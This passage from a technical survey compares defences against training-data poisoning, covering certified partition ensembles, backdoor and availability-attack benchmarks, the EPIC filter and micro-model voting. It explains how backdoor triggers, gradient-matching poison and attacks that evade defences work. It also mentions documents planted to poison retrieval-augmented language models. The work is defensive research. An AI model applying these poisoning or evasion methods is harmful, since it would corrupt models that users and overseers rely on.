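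Even a unanimous vote of 250 models is guaranteed to hold against at most 125 changes, so 250 models cannot certify any prediction against the 500 poisoned images in the running example.

### What the certificate leaves open

An attack that makes more than ρ changes may still fail. If the hash spreads 500 poisoned images roughly evenly over 250 parts, each part has about two among its 200 images. The proof then treats nearly all the models as lost, although many may still vote correctly. The certificate also ignores how small each change is. An availability attack that alters every image by a few steps of brightness changes every part, so the guarantee does not cover it.

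Published certified accuracies are measured on unaltered test images and do not extend to the same images with a backdoor trigger added. When a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it arrives, the defender can count the models' votes and compute a new certificate, but cannot do this in advance for every trigger an attacker might choose.

A successful backdoor also produces a large vote gap. Suppose the attacker has inserted 300 poisoned images, and 200 of the 250 models now classify the stickered sign as a speed-limit sign while the other 50 vote "stop". The formula gives a ρ of 74 or 75, which correctly means that removing that many training samples would not change the answer, but this does not help a defender who faces 300 poisoned images. The certificate also does not rule out that the sticker would fool models trained on clean data. Ruling that out requires a separate guarantee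 against changes to the input, which some ensembles add.

The certified figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker could use all the poisoned samples against each test image separately. A real attacker has to disturb all the targets with the same poisoned dataset. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the difference for a single poisoned sample and 50 models on CIFAR-10. Certifying each image separately guaranteed an accuracy of 67.9%, and considering the whole test set at once raised this to 68.8%.

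The difference may be larger for stronger attacks, but it is hard to compute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, write the problem as an integer program that finds the set of training samples whose alteration flips the most predictions in total. Solving it exactly is intractable for a large test set, so they split the test set into small groups, solve each separately and add up the flipped predictions, which gives a valid but weaker guarantee.

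### The cost in accuracy

Using more models allows a larger vote gap, but each model then trains on less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Training samples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
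| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, a model trained on 20 digits is right half the time, but 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. This ensemble tolerates 509 changes, or 0.8% of the training set, which is close to the poisoning rate of the running example. On CIFAR-10, the most changes an ensemble tolerates is nine in 50,000 images, or 0.02%. That ensemble classifies 70% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset. With 1,000 models, fewer than half the predictions are correct even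 without an attack, so certified accuracy can't reach 50%.

The results are much better if the attacker can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so a network can learn representations from all of them without labels, and only the labels have to be divided into parts. Levine and Feizi also assign the parts by the sorted order of the images, which labels don't affect, so each flip affects only one part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89% of clean images correctly and certified half the test set against 392 flips. It offers no guarantee against clean-label attacks or triggers, because both alter the images.

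### Getting more from the same votes

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned sample affects a model that votes for the winning class. *Finite Aggregation*, by Wang and colleagues, makes this harder for an attacker to achieve by reusing data across models. It splits the training set into k·d parts and trains k·d models, each on d of the parts. With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, there are 1,600 parts of about 31 images. Every model still trains on about 1,000 images, but each image is now used to train a specific set of 32 models.

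Those models do not all vote the same way. Suppose d is 16, and of the 16 models that use a certain part, ten vote "cat", four "dog" and two something else. Switching a "cat" vote to "dog" narrows the gap between the two by 2, and switching a vote for something else narrows it by 1, so poisoning that part can narrow the gap by up to 10 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 22 votes. The four models that already vote "dog" cannot narrow it further. If all 16 had voted "cat", the gap could have narrowed by 32. The certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the most damaging parts first, but it is still at least as large as the basic certificate for the same votes.

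*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses information that a simple vote discards. In the first round, every model votes for the class it scores highest. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scored higher. In the example with 250 models, the 40 that had voted for other classes now vote for "cat" or "dog". If 30 of them scored "cat" higher, the result is 180 to 70, and the gap grows from 90 to 110. If most of them scored "dog" higher, the gap would shrink.

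The attacker now has more ways to change the outcome. They can make "dog" win the run-off, or lift two classes above "cat" in the first round so that "cat" misses the run-off. They can also take first-round votes away from "dog" so that another class replaces it in the run-off and beats "cat". Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples each attack needs and use the smallest bound as the certificate.

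The table compares the certified accuracy of the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Networks trained | Certified at 10 changes | Certified at 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple partition vote | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Partition vote with run-off | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| 32 averaged networks per part | 1,600 | 60.9% | 47.0% |
| 32 averaged networks per part, with run-off | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

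The run-off requires no extra training. For k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. They also certified slightly more images at 20 changes (37.9% compared with 37.6%).

The headline gain of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation comes mostly from training many networks on each part with different random seeds and averaging their scores, an idea suggested by an anonymous reviewer. At 20 changes, averaging adds 27.0 points and the run-off another 0.7. The gain from averaging is itself puzzling, because going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised the certified share at 20 changes from 26% to 47%, but the same step added less than one point on the traffic signs. The 47% would be more convincing if someone reproduced it.

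### Certificates for random subsamples

Ordinary bagging also has a certificate if the subsamples are small, although it holds only with high probability. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider the probability that a model trained on a random subsample votes for each class. Let p_A be this probability for the winner and p_B for the runner-up. If the attacker alters r of the n training samples, a subsample of m draws misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Only the remaining subsamples can change their vote, and each can at worst switch from A to B. The prediction therefore holds if

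p_A − p_B > 2 · [1 − (1 − r/n)^m]

With 60,000 training samples, 100 draws per model and a gap of 0.5, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if up to 172 samples are altered. With 1,000 draws per model, the guarantee covers only 17 altered samples, so here too stronger protection requires smaller training sets. Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger number without assumptions about how the models learn.

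Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates the probabilities from their votes, with a safety margin. Each certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, and over many predictions some will be. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on 100 digits each and certified 91.1% of the MNIST test set against 100 poisoned samples.

Which kind of ensemble is stronger depends partly on how changes to the training data are counted. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 partition ensembles certified more than 46% of the test images at 10 poisoned samples and about 34% at 20, while random subsampling stayed below 40% and 25%, respectively. But Jia and colleagues count a replaced sample as one change, and Levine and Feizi count it as two. The 91.1% for 100 replaced digits is therefore fairly compared with the partition vote's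 86.5% at 200 changes.

Chen and colleagues choose the number and size of the training sets freely, as in bagging, but assign images to them with hash functions instead of random draws. One hash function divides 50,000 images into 50 parts of 1,000. To train 100 models, their method divides the images again with a second hash function. Each image is then in exactly two training sets, whereas random draws would put some images in many more.

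### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These methods all seem to face the same limit, because if each model needs many samples, only a few models can vote. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can do fundamentally better. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify a certain input reliably, then any defence with a training set of N samples can tolerate at most N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples.

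The intuition is that if one sample in n is poisoned, a random draw of n samples contains one poisoned sample on average, so a learner can hardly ever collect enough clean samples. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simple problems. In one, the samples fall into perfectly separated clusters, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. With k clusters, it needs on the order of k samples to see a sample from the relevant cluster. Each cluster holds 1/k of the data, so an attacker who relabels that share can falsify every label in one cluster. Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for inputs that have nothing in common, which the learner can only memorise, and for classes that form round Gaussian clouds.

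If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. Splitting N samples into parts of n gives N/n models. If the winner leads by 40% of the votes, the ensemble survives 0.2 · N/n changes, which differs from the conjectured limit only by a constant factor. The conjecture doesn't specify that factor, so a defender can't use it to work out whether the nine changes tolerated on CIFAR-10 could become 90.

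Base models that learn from less data may improve this defence. Wang and colleagues trained the base models on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the ensemble could have twice as many models and tolerate about twice as many poisoned samples. On the traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many. Jia and colleagues likewise certified considerably more robustness when they started from pretrained networks, though the pretraining data could also be poisoned.

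The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may therefore overestimate how effective attacks on overall accuracy are. Different inputs may require different poison, and a single poisoned dataset may not be able to hold enough of each kind.

### Measuring how many label flips each model can take

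The basic certificate assumes that a single flipped label can change any model's vote, which is far too pessimistic for most models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, a method that calculates how many flips it takes to change each model's vote to each class. It then finds the set of models that would change the outcome of the vote with the fewest flips in total.

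Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The basic certificate then guarantees that the prediction survives two or three flips, depending on the tie rule. If changing the vote of any of the eight models takes 20 flips, the attacker needs 60 or 80 flips to turn the required three or four models, so the prediction survives 59 or 79. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that finding the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction doesn't require searching the enormous number of combinations. It is enough to consider one rival class at a time and calculate when it overtakes the original winner, which is quick to do.

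Counting the flips for a single model is the harder task. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that extremely wide neural networks behave like simpler methods that compare a new input with every training sample. With strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, all training samples get the same weight whatever their labels. In the two-class case, the score for a test input is then a plain sum:

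score = Σᵢ yᵢ Qᵢ

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and Qᵢ measures the similarity between the test input and training sample i. The sign of the score decides the class. If five samples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2, the score is 12. Flipping the first label lowers it by 10, to 2, and also flipping the second lowers it by a further 8, to −6. No single flip can change the class, but these two do, so the certificate is exactly one flip.

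On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten such networks withstood a median of 219 flips, while an ensemble of 1,000 withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 networks withstood 356 flips, while 1,200 withstood only 82. A single network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the data, whereas under the old assumption no vote of 1,000 models can be certified beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ask whether partitioning adds robustness or mainly made robustness easy to prove.

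When an attacker changes only labels, this seriously challenges the advice to use as many parts as possible. It is less clear that the new certificates beat the old ones in practice. The 219 flips are fewer than the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with 1,000 models of a different kind, even though the newer median covers only correctly classified images. The exact results hold for infinitely wide networks and only approximately for real ones, and the strong regularisation reduces clean accuracy somewhat. For ensembles with more than two classes, the method gives upper and lower bounds, which are nearly equal. None of this applies to poisoned images, where the attacker changes the similarities as well as the labels.

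### Graphs and tabular data

Partitioning works worst when labels are scarce. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, partly by their links to other nodes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried simple partitioning on Cora-ML, a small citation graph with seven classes. With 281 parts, each model had four labelled papers on average, too few to cover every class. Even with 80 parts, accuracy dropped to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model.

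Dividing the links caused a different failure. With more than 50 parts, each part had so few links that the models did no better than a network that ignores links. Such a network is already immune to poisoned links, so the certificate provided no benefit.

As a remedy, Gosch and colleagues propose that each model fill in its own missing data. For labels, the method first spreads the few known ones along the links to neighbouring nodes. It then trains a model on the result and adds the model's most confident predictions as further labels. For links, it connects nodes that probably belong to the same class. The method processes each part of the data separately, so a poisoned label or link still reaches only one model and the certificate remains valid.

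Across three types of graph network, clean accuracy returned to about 80% for ensembles certified against flipped labels, 76% for those certified against poisoned links, and 67% for those certified against both. The method assumes that linked nodes tend to share a class, and adding links takes too much computation for large graphs.

For tabular data, a much smaller ensemble may be enough against an unskilled attacker. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, divided two-class datasets among at most 21 random forests, each of which is a vote among decision trees. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and altered random rows by setting values to zero, moving them into the other class's range, pushing them outside the valid range or flipping labels. Only label flipping did much damage to a single forest, and even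 the smallest ensemble protected against it.

This protection probably comes from averaging out errors rather than from keeping poison away from most of the models, since random flips reach all 21 forests at about the same rate as they would reach a single one. The certificate would also be small, because 21 voters can survive at most ten changes. It may not cover inserted rows, because Anisetti and colleagues add a step after the hash that deals the rows out in turn to give every forest an equal share. One extra row can then shift many others into different forests. Flipped labels do not have this effect, because the hash uses only the features.

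## Which defence works against which attack

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own attack or defence. They used different datasets, poisoning rates and networks, so an attack success rate of 10% in one paper may mean more or less protection than 5% in another. A few studies ran several defences under one protocol. The main ones each focus on one family of attacks, and none includes a partition ensemble.

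Cinà and colleagues sort about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences for image models, which makes over 3,000 possible pairs, and match them by strategy. A match means that a defence should work against an attack in principle, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. There are also gaps in the evidence for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of over 32 federated learning attacks and defences, notes that researchers usually evaluate defences against poisoned data separately from defences against poisoned model updates.

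### Backdoors under one protocol

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences. It uses five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and four networks, and reports 11,492 evaluations in total. A smaller 2022 edition covers eight attacks and nine defences, and its *Supplementary Material* lists the individual results.

The table compares the attack success rates of four of those nine defences on CIFAR-10, using a variant of ResNet-18. Two of the defences, spectral signatures and activation clustering, are filters. Networks usually learn a trigger faster than ordinary features, so anti-backdoor learning (ABL) picks out the 1% of samples whose loss falls fastest early in training and later makes the network unlearn them. Fine-tuning continues to train the backdoored network on 2,500 clean images.

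| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | ABL | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, wrong labels | 5% | 88.7% | 69.4% | 75.6% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| White square, wrong labels | 10% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Faint picture blended in, wrong labels | 5% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Faint picture blended in, wrong labels | 10% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
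| Patch on altered images, correct labels | 5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Patch on altered images, correct labels | 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

Wu and colleagues call the two filters "quite ineffective" and unsuitable for further use. That seems too harsh, because the filters could hardly have succeeded at these poisoning rates. At 5%, the attacker adds 2,500 relabelled images to a class of about 5,000. The benchmark sets spectral signatures to the 85th percentile, so the filter apparently deletes the highest-scoring 15% of each class. Even with perfect scores, it could then delete only about 1,125 of the 2,500 poisoned images. The remaining 1,375 are more than enough for the attack to work, since 500 gave the white square a 75% success rate without a defence. Tran and colleagues instead based the number of deletions on the expected amount of poison.

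Activation clustering has a similar problem. It treats the smaller of two clusters as poisoned, but at a 10% poisoning rate the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones. The filters were designed for poison that is a clear minority within its class, which is true of the benchmark only at its lower poisoning rates.

ABL has the best success rates in the table, but it reduced clean accuracy to between 66% and 84%. Wu and colleagues combine both effects in a single score:

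score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Negative changes count as zero, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Against the blended picture at 5%, ABL scores 0.86, although clean accuracy fell from 94% to 66%. In the same test, a model that answers "cat" to everything would score about 0.58, higher than no defence. The score is therefore useful only alongside the two figures used to calculate it.

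BackdoorBench includes neither partition ensembles nor ordinary adversarial training. A few of its defences use adversarial perturbations, but only to repair a model after training. The attacks come from earlier papers, and Wu and colleagues did not adapt them to each defence.

### Availability attacks under one protocol

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) did the same for availability attacks. In its main test, each of nine attacks altered every CIFAR-10 training image. Without a defence, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images correctly classified 6–23% of clean test images for eight of the attacks and 70% for the ninth, compared with 94% after training on clean images.

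Adversarial training with a limit of 8 raised accuracy to 70–83% against eight attacks. These figures are somewhat lower than those reported by the researchers who proposed the defence. Against an attack that uses an autoencoder, for instance, Qin and colleagues reached 77%, whereas Tao and colleagues had reached 83%. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model gave 66–89% accuracy, whereas Dolatabadi and colleagues had reported 86–92% for their own selection of attacks.

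The ninth attack, One-Pixel Shortcut, changes a single pixel in each image but can change it by any amount. Adversarial training left accuracy at 15%, the same as with no defence. Strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised it to 78%. Compression also beat adversarial training against five of the other eight attacks, and it needs almost no computation.

UEraser-Max, which Qin and colleagues developed themselves, did better than adversarial training against eight of the nine attacks, with accuracies of 78–94%. It makes several versions of each training image with strong random changes to colour and brightness, then trains on the version with the highest loss. Like adversarial training, it trains on a worst case, but its changes are large and visible, so an attacker's faint pattern is less likely to survive them.

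Adversarial training preserved more accuracy than compression when the poison was stronger. When Qin and colleagues doubled the size of Huang and colleagues' "unlearnable" noise from 8 to 16, accuracy fell from 83% to 78% under adversarial training and from 81% to 56% under compression. One of the nine attacks had been built to withstand adversarial training, using a smaller limit than the defender's, but accuracy under adversarial training was still 77%.

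Fowl and colleagues left a fifth of the data unaltered, but a defender may be able to skip all these methods with even less clean data. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. When 5% of the images were clean, undefended models reached 76–84% accuracy, about the same as adversarially trained models in APBench. When 10% were clean, the undefended models reached 82–89%. This may stop working, because *Beyond Full Poisoning* proposes an attack for partly poisoned datasets and reports that it remains effective when the defender mixes in clean data or trains adversarially.

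### Targeted attacks under one protocol

A defence against a targeted attack can look effective because the attack would have failed anyway. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that success rates depend heavily on the test set-up and that existing attacks may not work in realistic settings, so they defined a common set-up for comparing attacks.

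Shafahi and colleagues' attack had succeeded in every trial when the victim retrained only the last layer. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Schwarzschild and colleagues published, it succeeded in 22% of attempts in that kind of test when the attacker knew the network, 7% when the attacker did not, and about 1% against networks trained from scratch. In the same three settings, Bullseye Polytope, a stronger attack that surrounds the target's representation with poisoned images, succeeded in 85%, 8.5% and about 2% of attempts. Only *Witches' Brew*, the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, was a serious threat to a network trained from scratch, succeeding in 45% of attempts against ResNet-18.

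*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used this set-up to compare defences on 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching. Each dataset had one target and 500 altered images, with pixel values changed by at most 8.

Most of the poisoned images contribute nothing to the attack. When the victim trained from scratch, the attack succeeded with only about 8% of them (40 of the 500) and failed without those images. With small pixel changes, the attacker can match the target's gradient for only a few images. During training, the gradients of these few move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Each image starts from a different picture and its gradient takes a different path, so for a while its gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other poisoned images.

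Yang and colleagues' filter, EPIC, looks for this isolation:

1. Train for some epochs (passes through the data) as usual.
2. In each class, choose a set of images, for example a fifth of the class, whose gradients best represent the rest.
3. Assign every image to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Delete the representatives to which no other image was assigned.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

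The table compares EPIC with older defences. DeepKNN deletes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. Private training limits the influence of each image's gradient and adds noise. Created poison is Geiping and colleagues' version of adversarial training, in which half of each batch goes into the poison part.

| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy, 200 epochs | Time, 40 epochs |
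|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 15 min |
| DeepKNN | 21% | not run | 91.9% | not run | 145 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 10% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 11% | 84.2% | 90.9% | 31 min |
| Private training | 2% | 2% | 70.3% | 80.7% | 16 min |
| Created poison | 1% | not run | 90.7% | not run | 122 min |
| EPIC, one fifth as representatives | 1.3% | 1.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 19 min |

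Training on created poison and EPIC protect about equally well, so the choice between them depends mostly on computing time. EPIC also lowers accuracy, by five points after 200 epochs. Yang and colleagues found that a filter that deletes the images with the highest loss removes more clean images than EPIC and misses the effective poison.

With pixel changes of up to 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of attempts when there was no defence. Defending with created poison at the same setting reduced this to 10%, and EPIC reduced it to zero, in 20 trials. EPIC also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching, from 79% to 12%.

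Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much deleting images can disturb training, but the bound concerns the model's accuracy, not the attack. They did not test EPIC against an adaptive attack. To get past EPIC, an attacker would have to make the effective poisoned images follow similar paths, so that they form a group. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of computation, but they think choosing the starting images carefully is worth investigating.

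### The defences side by side

The next table adds results from single-method studies to these comparisons, so figures in different cells come from different protocols. "Untested" means that none of the studies mentioned so far tested that defence against that attack.

| Attack | Outlier filters | Adversarial training | Partition ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Paudice and colleagues: flipped labels are much harder to detect than optimised poison. Not adaptive. | Untested. | Levine and Feizi: half of CIFAR-10 test images certified against 392 flips. Covers adaptive attacks. |
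| Availability attack | Koh and colleagues: 3% poison raises a linear spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. Adaptive. Whole dataset altered: untested. | Qin and colleagues: accuracy of 70–83% against eight attacks, 15% against One-Pixel Shortcut. Mostly not adaptive. Wen and colleagues: 13 points lost. Adaptive. | Levine and Feizi: half of CIFAR-10 test images certified against nine changes. Covers adaptive attacks. Whole dataset altered: untested, and no certificate applies. |
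| Targeted clean-label attack | Yang and colleagues: success falls from 45% to 10–11% with older filters and 1% with EPIC. Not adaptive. | Yang and colleagues: created poison reduces success from 25% to 0–4%. Not adaptive. Geiping and colleagues: 0–10%. Mostly adaptive. | Levine and Feizi: the same certificate for nine changes. Attacks with hundreds of images: untested. |
| Backdoor | Wu and colleagues: success of 69% or more remains at a 5% poisoning rate. Not adaptive. Qi and colleagues: 69% remains after SPECTRE. Adaptive. | Weng and colleagues: success rises from 64% to 99.9%. Not adaptive. Gao and colleagues: falls from 97% to 2% with perturbations suited to the trigger. A weak adaptive attack also failed. | Success on images with a trigger: untested. Published certificates cover unaltered images only. |

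Outlier filters work when the poisoned data differs clearly from the clean data in whatever the filter measures. Spectral signatures, for example, prevented most of the gradient-matching attacks, in which the 500 poisoned images made up a tenth of their class. The method failed when a third or more of the class was poisoned.

Text filters show the same dependence. Wu and colleagues tested Onion, a defence that looks for words that don't fit their sentence, against two attacks that avoid conspicuous trigger words, and it hardly helped. On film reviews, one attack's success rate fell from 94% to 90% and the other's from 89% to 88%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers a related threat, in which an attacker plants documents for a language model to look up when it answers a question. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a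 low probability missed 93% of the planted documents in one attack and none in three others. It flagged at most 1% of the clean documents in each case, so the difference came almost entirely from how improbable the attackers' text was.

Adversarial training works only when the poison's changes are small by the same measure as the defender's perturbations. Neither One-Pixel Shortcut nor a sticker meets this condition. One-Pixel Shortcut alters very little of the picture, but it can turn a black pixel white, and a perturbation of 8 brightness steps cannot undo that.

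A partition ensemble's certificate depends only on the number of poisoned samples. Levine and Feizi's best certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine changes, which amount to four altered images. Gradient matching uses 500 poisoned images, and even the 40 effective ones are ten times that limit. The attack might still fail, since 40 images spread over 50 models average fewer than one per model. Yang and colleagues mention such ensembles but did not run one.

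### Why the rankings change

The poisoning rate affects both the attack and the defence. Without a defence, the white square in BackdoorBench succeeded in 1% of attempts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.5% and 95% at 10%. Because the attack rarely succeeds at the lowest rate anyway, a low success rate there is not evidence that a defence works. Filters tend to do worse as the poisoning rate rises, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a later version of the benchmark, attributes this to the larger number of poisoned samples they miss.

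Other defences can work better as the poisoning rate rises. When the attacker used correctly labelled images with a patch, the 500 images ABL picked out were all clean at a rate of 5% and all poisoned at 10%. Fine-tuning also went from useless to fairly effective between these rates. Wu and colleagues found that the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 5%, but only 92% at 10%, so it had more to learn at the higher rate. A likely reason is that 10% of CIFAR-10 is an entire class, which is more than an attacker would have reason to poison. If every training image of a ship carries the patch, the model never learns to recognise a ship without one, so fine-tuning on clean ships has to change it.

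How well a defence works also depends on the network. ABL reduced the white square's success rate from 95% to zero on the ResNet-18 variant, but only from 96% to 94% on VGG-19. On a vision transformer, fine-tuning removed the same backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 42%. On EfficientNet-B3, the backdoor's success rate was below 10% even with no defence, but clean accuracy was only 57%.

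Targeted attacks are similarly sensitive to the victim's architecture. On the leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues, gradient matching succeeds 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Availability attacks transfer much better between architectures. Qin and colleagues trained four other networks on images poisoned by two attacks computed on a ResNet-18, and the networks' accuracy stayed at 14–21%.

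Even the length of training can change how the defences rank. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, activation clustering was clearly ahead of spectral signatures after 40 epochs, at 9% against 17%. After 200 epochs the figures were 11% and 10%, which is not a meaningful difference with 100 trials, and spectral signatures kept accuracy two percentage points higher.

The defender's tuning data may be the least visible influence on how defences rank. Five of the nine defences in the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench use 5% of the training set as verified clean images, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. EPIC needs no verified clean images. A ranking that includes both defences that use a trusted set and defences that don't partly measures the value of that set.

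Defenders also have to choose settings without knowing the trigger or the target, so they cannot check which setting stops the attack. Wu and colleagues therefore kept each method's settings fixed and argue that sensitivity to them is part of a method's performance. This is a realistic test for a defender who has no information, but it puts filters at a disadvantage when their one important setting is the expected amount of poison. Studies that supply the exact number of poisoned images give these filters an unrealistic advantage.

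Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) holds the training loss near a chosen value while it tries to identify poisoned examples, and that value can determine whether the defence works. On German traffic signs with a one-pixel trigger, a value of 0.5 removed the backdoor and left 85% clean accuracy. At 0.9, clean accuracy was 0.5%, and the model gave the attacker's label to every image with the trigger.

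## Methods that join two or three of the defences

Each of the three defences has weaknesses that another might cover. An outlier filter misses poison that resembles clean data, adversarial training leaves wrong labels in place, and a partition ensemble trained on photographs can certify its predictions against only a handful of changes to the training data. Researchers have built several methods that join two of the defences. A defender can also join all three, but the order of the steps determines whether the ensemble's certificate still holds.

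### Models that vote on the training data

An ensemble can serve as a filter. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) deals with anomaly detectors for network traffic, which learn from recorded traffic what ordinary packets look like and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar. If the recording contains an attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal, and nobody can check millions of packets by hand.

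Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the recorded traffic into slices of about three hours and train a small detector, a "micro-model", on each slice.
2. Let every micro-model judge every packet in a further stretch of recorded traffic.
3. Give each packet a score, which is the share of micro-models that find it abnormal.
4. Remove the packets whose score exceeds a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

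The method relies on attacks being short. Suppose there are 100 micro-models and an attack appears in 20 of the slices. The 20 models trained on those slices accept its packets and the other 80 flag them, so the packets score 0.8. With V at 0.45, the filter removes any attack that appears in fewer than 55 slices. Lowering V to 0.15 raises this limit to 85 slices, but the filter also removes every ordinary packet that more than 15 models flag.

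Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic from three servers, including real attacks on web forum software. They used 300 hours for the micro-models, 100 for the final detector and 100 for testing. A detector called Anagram found none of the attack packets in the test data without the filter and all of them, on all three servers, with it. The detection rate of Payl, which has a different design, rose from 0% to 77% on the first server, from 40% to 61% on the second and from 64% to 87% on the third.

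Anagram's false alarm rate on the busiest server was 0.1%, but that server's test data contained about 775,000 packets, so this comes to roughly 775 false alarms for 99 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server to see whether they do any harm.

An attacker can defeat the vote by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the final detector's training data. When Cretu and colleagues did this, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The attack failed when they varied it automatically, with 20 different versions of the malicious code in each slice, because the micro-models still flagged the versions in the final detector's training data as abnormal.

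To counter poisoning, servers can exchange their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker is unlikely to saturate every site at once. In tests with four attacks, this raised the poisoned servers' average detection rates from 45–52% to 100%. Subtracting the shared patterns directly took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be ordinary at another. Rechecking the training packets individually avoided the extra false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes.

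The defender must therefore slice the data by something that confines the poison, such as time or source. Splitting the running example's 50,000 images at random into 100 slices would put about five of the 500 poisoned images in each, which resembles the attack that defeated the vote.

### Bagging that draws outliers less often

A filter must keep or delete a suspicious sample, but an ensemble can also use it less often. *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) treats poisoned samples as a kind of outlier. It builds on earlier findings that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most outlying samples are less likely to be drawn.

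If an outlier score gives each of the 500 poisoned images a tenth of the weight of a clean image, and each model trains on 50,000 draws, a given poisoned image appears in the training data of about 10% of the models instead of 63%. It therefore cannot change the majority vote alone. But together the poisoned images still account for about 50 of each model's draws. A filter that detects 90% of them would leave the same number, which may be enough for a targeted attack.

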